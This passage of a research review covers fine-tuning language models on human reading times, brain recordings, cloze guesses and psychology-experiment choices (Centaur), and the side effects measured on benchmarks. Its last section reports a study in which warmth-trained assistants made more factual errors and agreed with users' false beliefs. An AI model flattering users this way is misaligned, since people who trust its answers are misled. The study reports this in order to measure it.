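| GPT-2 small | 53.0 | 80.1 | 70.1 | 82.1% | 80.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 43.8 | 58.8 | 55.5 | 82.7% | 82.2% | 78.8% |
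| GPT-2 large | 39.2 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 83.6% | 80.7% | 77.2% |

Garden-path training raised GPT-2 small's average surprisal by ln(80.1/53.0), or about 0.41 nats per token. The model now assigns a typical token about two thirds of its earlier probability. At that rate, a 20-token sentence becomes about 3,800 times less probable. On the other two collections of texts, average surprisal rose by about 0.5 nats per token.

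The figure for GPT-2 large is less representative. Its standard error is 14 points over 23 runs, which suggests that a few very bad runs raised the average.

Yoshida and colleagues write that general abilities are "largely preserved". They compare the scores with chance, which is a perplexity of 50,257 and a BLiMP accuracy of 50%.

The differences between the original GPT-2 models are a more useful standard than chance, because a model with a perplexity of 1,000 would easily beat chance despite being far worse than any version of GPT-2. GPT-2 large has more than six times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and it does better by 0.30 nats per token on these texts and by 1.5 points on BLiMP. Garden-path training made GPT-2 small worse by more than that on both measures, at 0.41 nats per token and 1.8 points. After the training, GPT-2 medium predicted text less well than the original GPT-2 small.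 The claim is better supported for grammar, since GPT-2 medium lost only half a point on BLiMP.

Matching readers on garden paths need not raise perplexity this much, because such sentences are rare in ordinary writing. Even if one token in 1,000 were the critical word of a garden path, and training added 30 nats to its surprisal, the average would rise by only 0.03 nats. The rest of the increase must come from other words. Some of it may reflect a closer match to readers on those words, since the loss included them. But as in the original method, the penalty applied only to the regression coefficients, so nothing kept average surprisal low.

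In all three model sizes, garden-path training raised perplexity more than relative-clause training did, but relative-clause training lowered BLiMP accuracy more. Which training appears more harmful therefore depends on whether the damage is measured by perplexity or BLiMP.

The garden-path result for perplexity is easier to explain, because garden-path training mainly raises surprisal. If it raises the surprisal of both sentences in a BLiMP pair, the same sentence may remain the more probable one. Relative-clause training instead makes a verb less probable where English grammar requires one. That could disturb the grammatical knowledge that BLiMP tests, but the team reports only overall scores, so it is unclear whether the errors involve relative clauses.

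### Whether surprisal theory can still be refuted

Yoshida and colleagues call their result an existence proof. It weakens the argument that the theory must be wrong because no language model predicts the full garden-path effect, but it does not show that readers actually have such expectations. They accept that reanalysis could still take place.

Recent evidence from eye movements supports reanalysis as the cause of part of the delay. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the eye movements of 368 people reading the same kinds of sentences with 409 sets of surprisals from existing models. When readers moved straight on from the critical word, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on it than in the clear version, averaged over the three types of garden path. GPT-2 predicted a delay of 12 milliseconds.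 When readers looked back from the following word, they took 584 milliseconds longer to get past that word, and no model predicted more than 29.

In self-paced reading, earlier words disappear, so readers cannot look back, and any time they spend repairing a misreading delays the next key press. Yoshida and colleagues may therefore have trained GPT-2 to assign lower probabilities to words where readers spend longer on repair. Their models could be tested on the eye movements. The original GPT-2 already predicts delays fairly accurately when readers move on without looking back, so a model that predicts delays several times as long would probably overestimate them in those cases.

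Yoshida and colleagues also think their success raises a problem for surprisal theory. The theory holds that some probability distribution explains reading times but does not specify which one. If researchers are free to train a model however they like, they might be able to construct a distribution that fits any reading behavior, and then no reading experiment could count against the theory.

Cotterell, whose proof makes the same point in general form, argues that researchers used to avoid the problem by assuming, without saying so, that the right model was the one that best matched a large body of text. This made the theory testable, because it implied that better language models would predict reading times better. That prediction failed among larger models, where the better ones predicted reading times worse, and Cotterell finds no accepted principle to replace the assumption.

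Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make the theory testable again. One is to restrict how researchers obtain the probabilities, for example by training models only on as much text as a person encounters, and perhaps by forbidding fine-tuning on reading times. The other is to require that the competing sentence structures and their probabilities exist in the reader's brain, where neuroscientists could look for them.

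Researchers could also reject models that lose their knowledge of grammar during fine-tuning, since matching readers should not require that loss. The relative-clause models fail this test more clearly than the garden-path models, although their perplexity rose less.

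## Brain recordings, gaze and human guesses as training signals

Researchers have trained language models on brain recordings, eye movements and people's guesses of the next word, and most of the models did at least as well on language tasks as before. But few of these experiments measured perplexity, which rose when GPT-2 was trained to predict reading times.

### BERT and readers' brain activity

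Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, fine-tuned BERT on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, shown one word every half second. Nine readers provided fMRI scans, which show where the brain is active by tracking blood oxygen. Eight provided MEG recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic field and are fast enough to separate the responses to single words.

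The team added a linear layer to BERT to predict the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, from BERT's output. BERT received the 20 words preceding each fMRI image, because blood oxygen peaks five to eight seconds after neurons become active. For the main models, the team first trained only the new layer for 10 passes through the data, then the whole model for 20 more, minimizing the mean squared error.

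Fine-tuned BERT predicted brain activity on held-out parts of the chapter better than the original BERT with its own trained linear layer, especially in language areas. A version tuned on one reader also better predicted the other readers' brain activity.

The team tested two versions of the model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to look for side effects. One version had learned from MEG and then fMRI, and the other from both at once. The table shows seven of the tasks.

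| GLUE task | Original BERT | MEG, then fMRI | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 57.29 | 57.63 | 57.97 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 93.00 | 93.23 | 91.62 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 89.70 | 89.32 | 88.60 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 83.95 | 84.26 | 84.08 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 89.04 | 91.73 | 91.49 |
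| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 61.01 | 65.42 | 62.02 |
| WNLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 53.52 | 53.80 | 51.97 |

Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the brain training clearly did no harm, which is a little too strong for the version trained on both at once, since it lost more than a point on three tasks. The gains are uncertain too. The largest, 4.4 points on RTE, amounts to about 12 of 277 test items. The team also took the original BERT's scores from published figures instead of running it themselves, so small differences in training could explain some of the changes.

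GLUE also differs from BLiMP and LAMBADA, which Kiegeland and colleagues gave GPT-2 without training it on either task. BERT needs further training on each GLUE task before it can answer, and that training could repair earlier damage. Schwartz and colleagues did not test whether BERT had become worse at its original task, filling in missing words.

### Brain-tuning of speech models

More recent work has used models that process recorded speech. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024) coined the term brain-tuning for training these models on fMRI data. The study used Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, which learn by predicting hidden stretches of audio, and the part of the speech recognizer Whisper that processes sound. Each has about 90 million parameters and 12 transformer layers.

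The recordings came from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories from a podcast. The procedure averages the model's outputs o₁ to o_N over an audio clip, and a linear layer W turns the average into predicted responses. Apart from a constant, the loss is

loss = ‖r − W · mean(o₁, …, o_N)‖²

where r is the list of recorded responses. It included only voxels with a reliable signal, between 30,000 and 50,000 per person. The team froze the first stage, which extracts features from the sound, and trained all the transformer layers together with W. They made a separate model for each listener and stopped training when the error on two held-out stories no longer fell.

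Brain-tuning improved the match to activity in the brain's higher language areas by about 30% for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. The team then gave the models six tasks:

- transcribing speech (Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT only)
- identifying the speech sounds in a clip
- recognizing single spoken words
- matching a spoken request to an action, such as setting an alarm
- telling apart three types of sentence from a speech corpus
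- recognizing a speaker's emotion

All the models improved on every task they were tested on except emotion recognition, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Recognising emotion depends heavily on tone of voice, so a small loss there would fit a shift from sound towards meaning. The models reconstructed basic acoustic features almost as well as before, with a slight decline in the later layers.

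For all tasks except transcription, the team trained a simple classifier on each layer's output and averaged the scores over layers. This average can rise because weak layers improve, even if the best layer does not.

The study included controls that the reading-time experiments lacked. When the team paired the audio with fMRI responses to other parts of the stories, the models generally did worse on the tasks than the original models. Training Wav2vec2.0 further on the story audio alone, with its original objective, made almost no difference. The benefit therefore depended on the correct brain responses, not just on training on more speech.

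The gains may not have depended on using brain responses, though. The team also trained Wav2vec2.0 to predict the internal representations that GPT-2 and Llama 2, a larger text model, formed for the same stories. Both versions improved on speech sounds and sentence types, the two tasks that had gained most from brain-tuning. The Llama 2 version did slightly better than the brain-tuned model.

In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained one model on brain recordings from three people at once, with about 16 hours of listening from each. They used rank-8 LoRA, which trained only 0.625% of the parameters. Neither a higher rank nor full fine-tuning worked better. The model's match to brain activity rose by up to 50%, and the tuned model needed only about a fifth as much data from a new person to equal the original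 model's best result.

With any amount of training data, the brain-tuned models did at least as well as the originals on speech sounds and sentence types. Moussa and Toneva say this rules out catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities, but two tasks are too few to show that, especially the two that had gained most in the earlier study. Both tasks also test phonetics more than meaning, since the sentence types differ mainly in how they cover the sounds of English.

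Brain-tuning can even make a model worse at predicting activity in some brain areas. In *BrainWavLM* (2025), fine-tuning another speech model on fMRI improved predictions by 12.5% on average but made them notably worse in the early auditory cortex, which handles basic properties of sound. Moussa and Toneva found a slight decline there too. They suggest the much larger language areas may dominate the loss, though they also looked mainly at the later layers, which carry less information about sound.

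The main improvement seems to carry over to other ways of measuring brain activity. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) describes a speech model that was tuned on three people's fMRI scans and then frozen. The tuned model was better at predicting electrical recordings taken directly from other people's brains, which were sampled at 40 times the rate of the fMRI scans.

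### Gaze as an aid to a task

Most work with eye movements uses them to help a model learn a particular task. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) describes several methods. Some researchers add fixation times to the word embeddings. Others use gaze to adjust the model's attention, or put the words in the order a reader looked at them. Malmaud and colleagues instead trained a transformer to answer multiple-choice questions and predict reading times together, so it needed no gaze data after training.

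Eye-tracking data is scarce, so many studies generate artificial gaze data with a second model, which lets them test on large benchmarks such as GLUE. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that adding gaze data improved results on GLUE, question answering and the detection of sarcasm and hate speech.

These gains are compatible with Kiegeland and colleagues' finding that training GPT-2 on reading times did not improve it on language tasks. Gaze-augmented models are usually also trained on correct answers to the task, which directly rewards a better task score, whereas GPT-2 was trained only to fit reading times. An improvement on the trained task also does not show whether the model became worse at anything else.

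### Cloze Distillation

The guesses in the Provo Corpus come from the cloze task, in which people supply the next word of a text. An example from *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) is "He hated bees and feared encountering a ...".

Eisape, Zaslavsky and Levy (2020), in *Cloze Distillation*, used the Provo guesses to train a small LSTM. The loss combines people's guesses with ordinary next-word training:

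loss = α · KL(people‖model) + (1 − α) · surprisal(actual next word)

The paper prints a minus sign between the terms, but its diagram shows a plus. A minus would reward the model for assigning the actual word a low probability.

For a single context, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are a mixture of people's guesses, weighted by α, and the actual word, weighted by 1 − α. In one Provo passage, "With schools still closed, cars still buried and streets still" is followed by "blocked". Only 7% of people guessed "blocked", while "closed" and "covered" were the most common answers. With α at 0.65, the best probability for "blocked" is 0.65 × 0.07 + 0.35, or about 0.40, and the other 0.60 goes to people's other guesses. Under ordinary next-word training, the best probability for "blocked" would be 1.

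Eisape and colleagues trained on 54 of the 55 passages, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every passage and for 21 values of α. The correlation between surprisal and gaze duration rose steadily with α. When α was about 0.65 or higher, the new surprisals significantly improved the prediction of reading times over the original model's surprisals.

Fine-tuning improved text prediction on Provo for most values of α, most of all at intermediate values. The original model averaged 8.58 bits of surprisal per word. The plotted averages all lie between about 8.45 and 8.65 bits, so the improvement was at most about 0.13 bits, equivalent to a 9% drop in perplexity.

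Eisape and colleagues consider this drop not significant because it is smaller than a standard deviation of 1.86 bits. But in their results, that is the standard deviation of the KL divergence, and it measures how much passages differ from one another, not how consistently one model beats another on the same passages. It is therefore the wrong figure to compare the drop with, and it remains unclear whether the improvement was real.

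The experiment includes ordinary next-word training on the same passages (α = 0), a control that was missing for GPT-2. Intermediate values of α gave lower surprisal, so people's guesses may have added something useful. But all the test passages came from Provo, and the model had previously learned from Wikipedia. Its perplexity could have risen on other kinds of text.

People's guesses also predicted the text better than the LSTM did. Surprisal averaged 3.99 bits when calculated from the guesses, compared with 8.58 for the LSTM and 6.11 for GPT-2 large. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a statistical adjustment gave words that nobody had guessed a probability above zero. Still, a model as weak as the LSTM could get better at predicting text by moving towards people's guesses.

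### Training on what readers know

Škrjanec and Demberg trained on text from the reader's field instead of human measurements. They used a German GPT-2-type model with 163 million parameters. The texts came from Wikipedia and a popular-science website, with about 10.6 million words on biology and about 6.5 million on physics. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small new layers inserted into a frozen model.

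The table shows the total gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal to the regression, for 75 students of biology or physics.

| Reading measure | Original model | Model matched to the text | Model matched to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass time | 77.2 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Go-past time | 110.6 | 114.5 | 154.6 |
| Total reading time | 141.3 | 145.4 | 175.8 |

Matching the model to the reader improved the fit by 11%, 40% and 24% over the original. The team chose the amount of training that gave the best fit to this same reading data, which inflates the gains somewhat. But the fit of the text-matched models hardly changed with more training, so this choice probably doesn't explain why they did much worse on the last two measures.

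As training continued, perplexity on general Wikipedia text first fell and then rose in every case except the biology adapter. With full fine-tuning on physics, the fit to reading times peaked at roughly the point where general perplexity started to rise. Training could therefore improve both at first, but it made both worse if it went on too long.

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, found something similar with brain data. They trained three small GPT-2 models on three quarters of the Harry Potter chapter, again using only next-word prediction. Unlike Oh and colleagues, they tested the models on text left out of training. On this remaining quarter, the models became better at predicting both the text and readers' fMRI responses.

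### Possible reasons for the better outcomes

One obvious difference is that brain-tuning uses a separate output layer, so the human data never acts directly on the probability of a word. In the reading-time experiments, GPT-2 could improve its score only by changing its surprisal values. Brain-tuning still affects word probabilities, because it also changes the layers beneath the output layer, which the model uses to predict words. Training on shuffled fMRI data harmed the speech models even though it used the same kind of output layer. None of these experiments trained one model both ways on the same human data, so how much protection the separate layer gives is conjecture.

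Keeping the original objective alongside the human data may matter more. Cloze Distillation offers some direct evidence, since text prediction was best when the loss included both, although the differences were small. The cloze target also covers all the words people guessed, whereas the reading-time reward depends only on the word that appears and lets average surprisal drift. This drift could plausibly explain the different outcomes, but that is untested.

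In the brain-tuning studies, more training data produced larger gains. But the amount of data does not explain why GPT-2 got worse, since Cloze Distillation used only 2,685 training examples, far fewer than Dundee provided, without an apparent loss on Provo. Each fMRI image supplies tens of thousands of values, compared with one reading time per word, but nobody has tested whether this richer target prevents damage.

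The choice of tests probably explains part of the contrast. The brain-tuned speech models were trained on brain recordings of people listening to speech, then tested on speech tasks. Their small losses were on emotion and acoustic features, which depend less on meaning. GPT-2's clearest loss was in perplexity, and the brain-tuning experiments had no equivalent measure.

Perhaps human data helps mainly when it contains information that the model lacks. Moussa and colleagues found smaller gains in larger models when the amount of fMRI data was fixed, and Merlin and Toneva also found that the benefit of their training shrank with model size. Llama 2's representations worked about as well as brain recordings for the speech models, which suggests that those models needed richer information about language, not necessarily from humans. If so, current models have less to gain from human data than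 the small models in these experiments. Repeating Cloze Distillation with increasingly large models, and measuring perplexity on unrelated text, would show whether the benefit turns into a loss.

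## Centaur: training on ten million human choices

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that people had made in psychology experiments. Llama 3.1 70B is an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as GPT-2 large. The fine-tuned model, also called Centaur, predicted people's choices much better than Llama did and scored about as well on standard benchmarks. Another team later trained smaller models in nearly the same way. These models also became better at predicting choices, but most got worse at mathematics.

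### Psych-101 and the training method

The training data, Psych-101, is the predecessor of Psych-201 and consists of the same kind of transcripts. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, an average of about 178 choices per person. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between slot machines called M and V. A typical line records that the participant pressed M and got 65 points, with double angle brackets around the M to mark it as the person's choice. Other experiments involve gambles, memory tests or sorting shapes into categories.

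Centaur learned by ordinary next-token prediction, except that only the human responses counted:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(choiceᵢ | everything earlier in the session)

Here N is the number of choices. The instructions and results serve as context, but the model gets no credit for predicting them.

The team used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen original weights to four bits each. They placed rank-8 matrices beside every weight matrix in the attention and feedforward parts of the model. These added about 105 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%. Training took five days on one GPU and made one pass through the data, in roughly 1,700 updates of 32 sessions each. Longer training led to overfitting.

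### Better predictions of people's choices

The team tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of training. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama. Fine-tuning therefore raised the typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigned to a person's actual choice from 0.56 to 0.64. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56 nats, so Llama was already nearly as good before fine-tuning.

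Centaur also beat Llama on new experiments. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and Centaur scored 0.51 to Llama's 0.63 (lower is better). On logic questions based on a law-school admission test, a subject the team had deliberately kept out of Psych-101, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. In their later study of post-training, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also predicted people better than its base model on unfamiliar Psych-201 tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. That is at least twice the losses they measured from instruction tuning and reasoning training.

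The improvement depended on the human data. The team also tested three versions of Llama fine-tuned for other purposes, such as following instructions and reasoning. None predicted the choices in Psych-101 better than the base model.

### The check for side effects

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur for side effects on metabench, a condensed version of six standard benchmarks. These include MMLU, the GSM8K collection of school-level mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Centaur performed as well as Llama overall and significantly better on TruthfulQA.

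The TruthfulQA result is surprising for a model trained to imitate people, but Psych-101 probably contains few popular misconceptions for Centaur to copy, because most of the dataset concerns learning and decision-making.

The check covers knowledge, common sense and some mathematics, but the paper shows the scores only in a chart. The check does not include a grammar test such as BLiMP or perplexity on ordinary text, the measure that worsened most clearly in GPT-2. Most of the benchmarks depend only on which of a few answers the model ranks first, so its probabilities could become less accurate without affecting the scores.

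Centaur also did better than Llama on all the tests in CogBench, which are based on seven psychology experiments. These tests closely resemble the training data, so they cannot show whether Centaur lost unrelated abilities.

### Losses in smaller models

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen base models from four families, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 using the same loss as Centaur. They mainly studied how well the models predict choices, but they also ran a much broader check of general abilities on eight of them, all trained with rank 16. The table shows changes in percentage points. The planning column averages 14 tests of formal planning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage.

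| Base model | GSM8K | metabench average | Planning | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25 | −7 | −4 | +2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −15 | −5 | −7 | +1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −5 | −3 | −5 | +3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −17 | −1 | −6 | +2 |
| Qwen3 14B | −12 | −2 | −5 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −5 | −3 | −15 | +2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | −2 | −2 | +3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −10 | −2 | −3 | +2 |

GSM8K and planning scores each fell significantly in six of the eight models. The metabench average hides much of the damage. In Qwen3 14B, the average fell by only 2 points, although the GSM8K score fell by 12.

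LAMBADA scores rose slightly in every model, whereas they tended to fall when Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reading times. The rise is some evidence that the models still predicted ordinary text well. But LAMBADA tests only whether a model predicts one word per passage correctly, and Oh and Gobet did not measure perplexity.

They suggest that larger models have enough capacity for both the new ability and the old ones. The results fit this only loosely, since Qwen3 8B lost more on GSM8K than Qwen3 4B, and the largest Llama model lost more than the two smaller ones. Small models may also solve so few of the problems before fine-tuning that their scores can't fall much.

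Alternatively, the models may have kept their mathematical ability but changed how they answer. Language models usually solve such problems by writing out several steps, while training on Psych-101 rewards short responses, often a single letter, so a model might afterwards give its answer too early. Reading the models' solutions would show whether this happened. Qwen3 0.6B gained 56 points on one of five ethics tests, which also looks like a change in how the model answers and is unlikely to reflect better moral judgement.

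Qwen3 0.6B lost 9 points on metabench's MMLU questions, but the drop was not statistically significant, presumably because the condensed test has few questions. A loss of several points in Centaur could also have gone unnoticed. None of the eight models improved significantly on TruthfulQA.

### How rank and size affect the fit

On the experiments in Psych-101, fine-tuning lowered the negative log-likelihood about ten times as much as increasing model size did. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.188 nats on average across the same eight models, while the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B was 0.019 nats better than the fine-tuned Qwen3 0.6B.

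A higher rank could make up for a smaller model. Oh and Gobet reran Centaur with current software, which gave slightly worse scores than the published ones. They then looked for the smallest model that matched this rerun at each rank. They needed 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, 1.7 billion at rank 16 and 0.6 billion at rank 32.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from Psych-201 that were new to the models. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, compared with 0.509 to 0.537 on Psych-101. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the original Qwen3 14B on the new experiments. A larger base model would therefore often predict behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment better than a small fine-tuned one, without any side effects from fine-tuning.

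A small model with a high rank and a large model with a low rank can fit familiar experiments equally well, but they may not lose the same amount of performance on other tasks. Oh and Gobet tested general abilities only at rank 16, so their results cannot show whether a lower rank would have preserved the models' mathematical ability.

### Possible reasons why Centaur lost little

Centaur's training updated only 0.15% of its 70 billion weights, but that is still almost as many weights as GPT-2 small has in total. Oh and Gobet also used LoRA, and their models still got worse at mathematics. Neither team compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Psych-101, so these studies cannot show how much LoRA helped.

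A large model may also need to change less. Qwen3 0.6B improved by 0.203 nats on Psych-101 during fine-tuning, while Qwen3 14B improved by 0.138 because it predicted people's choices better to begin with. By the same reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B would need to change relatively little. Other abilities can still decline, as they did in Qwen3 14B, which dropped 12 points in mathematics.

The training target was probably gentler than reading times. Centaur's loss directly rewards accurate probabilities, whereas the reading-time reward let average surprisal drift.

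The target also conflicts less with predicting ordinary text. Reading times come from ordinary sentences, but the choices in Psych-101 appear in transcripts with an unusual format, so a model could in principle learn to predict them without changing its predictions for a newspaper article. But the loss includes no ordinary text and no KL penalty, so nothing prevents training from changing the model's other predictions as it makes the choices more probable.

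Finally, the data was large and varied. Centaur was trained on each session only once, so it had much less opportunity than GPT-2 to memorize its training examples. With 160 experiments, a change that helps in one task but hurts in others also helps little overall. Yet the transcripts are all similar in form, and none of them contains an essay or a long calculation. Oh and Gobet trained models on smaller samples of Psych-101, but each sample included all 160 experiments, and they did not test the models' general abilities. Training on an equal number of choices from a single experiment would show whether variety protects those abilities.

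The smaller models shared three of these four features: they trained few weights, used the same target and learned from the same data. Those three are therefore not enough to protect mathematical ability. Centaur may have done better because it is larger, but it also had a lower rank and belongs to the Llama family, which lost less on GSM8K than Qwen3 did. The original check was also less sensitive, which may account for some of the difference.

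Training on human data can also make a model much worse at predicting human choices. A different team made Socrates by fully fine-tuning two chat models on 2.9 million responses from social-science experiments. When Oh and Gobet tested the Llama version on Psych-101, its average loss was 15.07 nats per response, compared with 0.92 for the base model Llama 3.1 8B. It gave the typical human choice a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

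A random guess between two keys would do far better, so Socrates had probably stopped giving much probability to answers in the format of Psych-101. Oh and Gobet point out that Socrates had learned to predict how groups of people with certain characteristics respond, not what one person does from trial to trial. The starting models, the amount of training and the number of trained weights also differed, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

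### Whether Centaur uses the task or only the sequence of choices

Critics argue that Centaur's success is partly a proxy failure. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the task description and left little more than the person's earlier choices. People often repeat their choices, so if someone has pressed M on 15 of the last 16 trials, M is a good guess for the next one, whatever the machines pay out. A model that relies on such patterns can predict choices without representing the reasons for them.

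Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur follows instructions by changing its questions to include "Please choose option A". A person would choose A, but Centaur tended to stick to the original answers. Ding compares it to a student who has learned exam tricks without understanding the material, and notes that a test with the same kinds of questions as the training data would not reveal this. If the original Llama would have followed the instruction, Centaur's failure is also a side effect of fine-tuning.

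Xie and Zhu, like Liu and Ding, used only four experiments each. Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on 27, removing information from the transcripts in three steps. They first deleted the instructions. Next they also replaced the details of what people saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "some points". In the last step they left only the available keys and the sequence of choices. They measured how much of the model's advantage over random guessing remained:

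retention = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL with the full transcript)

Here k is the number of options, NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and ln k is the NLL of random guessing. Mean retention across eight models was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the details masked and −0.26 with only the choices. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models depend mainly on what participants saw and the results they got.

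They also ran the test on Centaur itself. The table shows its negative log-likelihood on four two-option experiments, where random guessing scores 0.69.

| Experiment | Full transcript | No instructions | Details masked | Choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between products rated by experts | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Turning over cards or stopping | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Choosing between two slot machines | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
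| Choosing spaceships and aliens to find treasure | 0.48 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 1.23 |

Centaur clearly needs the experts' ratings to predict which product people choose. In the card task, it keeps about 83% of its advantage over guessing when it sees only the choices, which fits the critics' explanation well. Removing the instructions makes little difference in any of the four tasks, which also supports part of the criticism. But after dozens of trials, the transcript usually makes the task clear, so even a model that understood the instructions might not need them.

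The masking test probably exaggerates how much the details matter. A model that had only lost useful information could still score 0.69 by guessing at random. A score of 1.18 means that the model made confident wrong predictions, probably because the masked transcripts looked unlike anything in its training data. In four of the 27 experiments, leaving more text in the transcript made predictions worse, and Oh and Gobet suspect that the models treated phrases such as "some points" as real results. A fairer test would be to train a new model on the choices alone and see how close it came to Centaur.

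Oh and Gobet's second test avoids this problem by changing only the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were independent. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that uses the order of trials only where order matters would behave this way, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule.

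Fine-tuning may be unnecessary for some experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship task without training them on it. Some fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur, and the difference was not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues take this as a reason not to treat a good fit as evidence of human-like thinking. Researchers can also sometimes get comparable predictions by changing the prompt, which leaves the model's weights and other abilities intact.

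## Training for warmth and personality

Developers also fine-tune chat assistants towards a style of writing, such as a friendly tone, rather than towards records of people's reading times or choices. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five assistants to sound warmer. Most of the models scored about as well as before on MMLU and the GSM8K mathematics problems, but in conversation they made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' mistakes.

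### How the models learned to sound warm

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, all of which had already been post-trained as assistants. The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The team selected 1,617 conversations, spread evenly over six types, including factual questions, creative writing and requests that ChatGPT had refused.

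GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 answers in these conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed it to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validating feelings and saying "we", but to keep every fact unchanged. They printed these instructions in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The team trained the four open-weight models with rank-8 LoRA. They trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which changes all the weights. They used the versions saved after two passes through the data, because warmth rose sharply up to that point and then levelled off.

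To score warmth, they used SocioT Warmth, which compares how probable GPT-2 finds an answer after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said":

warmth = log P(answer | warm speaker) − log P(answer | cold speaker)

The warm speakers are a friend, lover, mentor and idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator. An answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if GPT-2 assigns it twice the probability from a warm speaker as from a cold one.

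SocioT Warmth is only a rough guide. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) had people rate answers for empathy, then compared the ratings in pairs. The score matched people's judgement of which answer was more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance. But empathy is not quite warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues had confirmed with human raters that their trained models sounded warmer. The training therefore achieved its aim, and the extra errors are a side effect.

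### Errors, sadness and false beliefs

The team tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and medicine (MedQA). They reworded the medical exam questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers. In one example, a warm Llama 3.1 70B wrote to a user that many vegetarian foods in shops can contain hidden meat.

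The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tests. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The team then added a sentence or two to the same questions. The table shows how much higher the error rate was for the warm models than for the originals. Most of the figures are estimates from regressions that adjust for differences between models and tests.

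| What the user added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| A remark about their relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

A typical prompt containing a wrong belief was "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call agreement with such statements sycophancy. The original models also made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm models' error rate on these prompts was 11 percentage points higher than theirs. The warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher without a suggestion, so increased sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

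The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages are lower, so that range presumably describes particular models under the worst conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that messages that combine a factual question with emotion and personal details may be rare in practice.

### What the standard benchmarks missed

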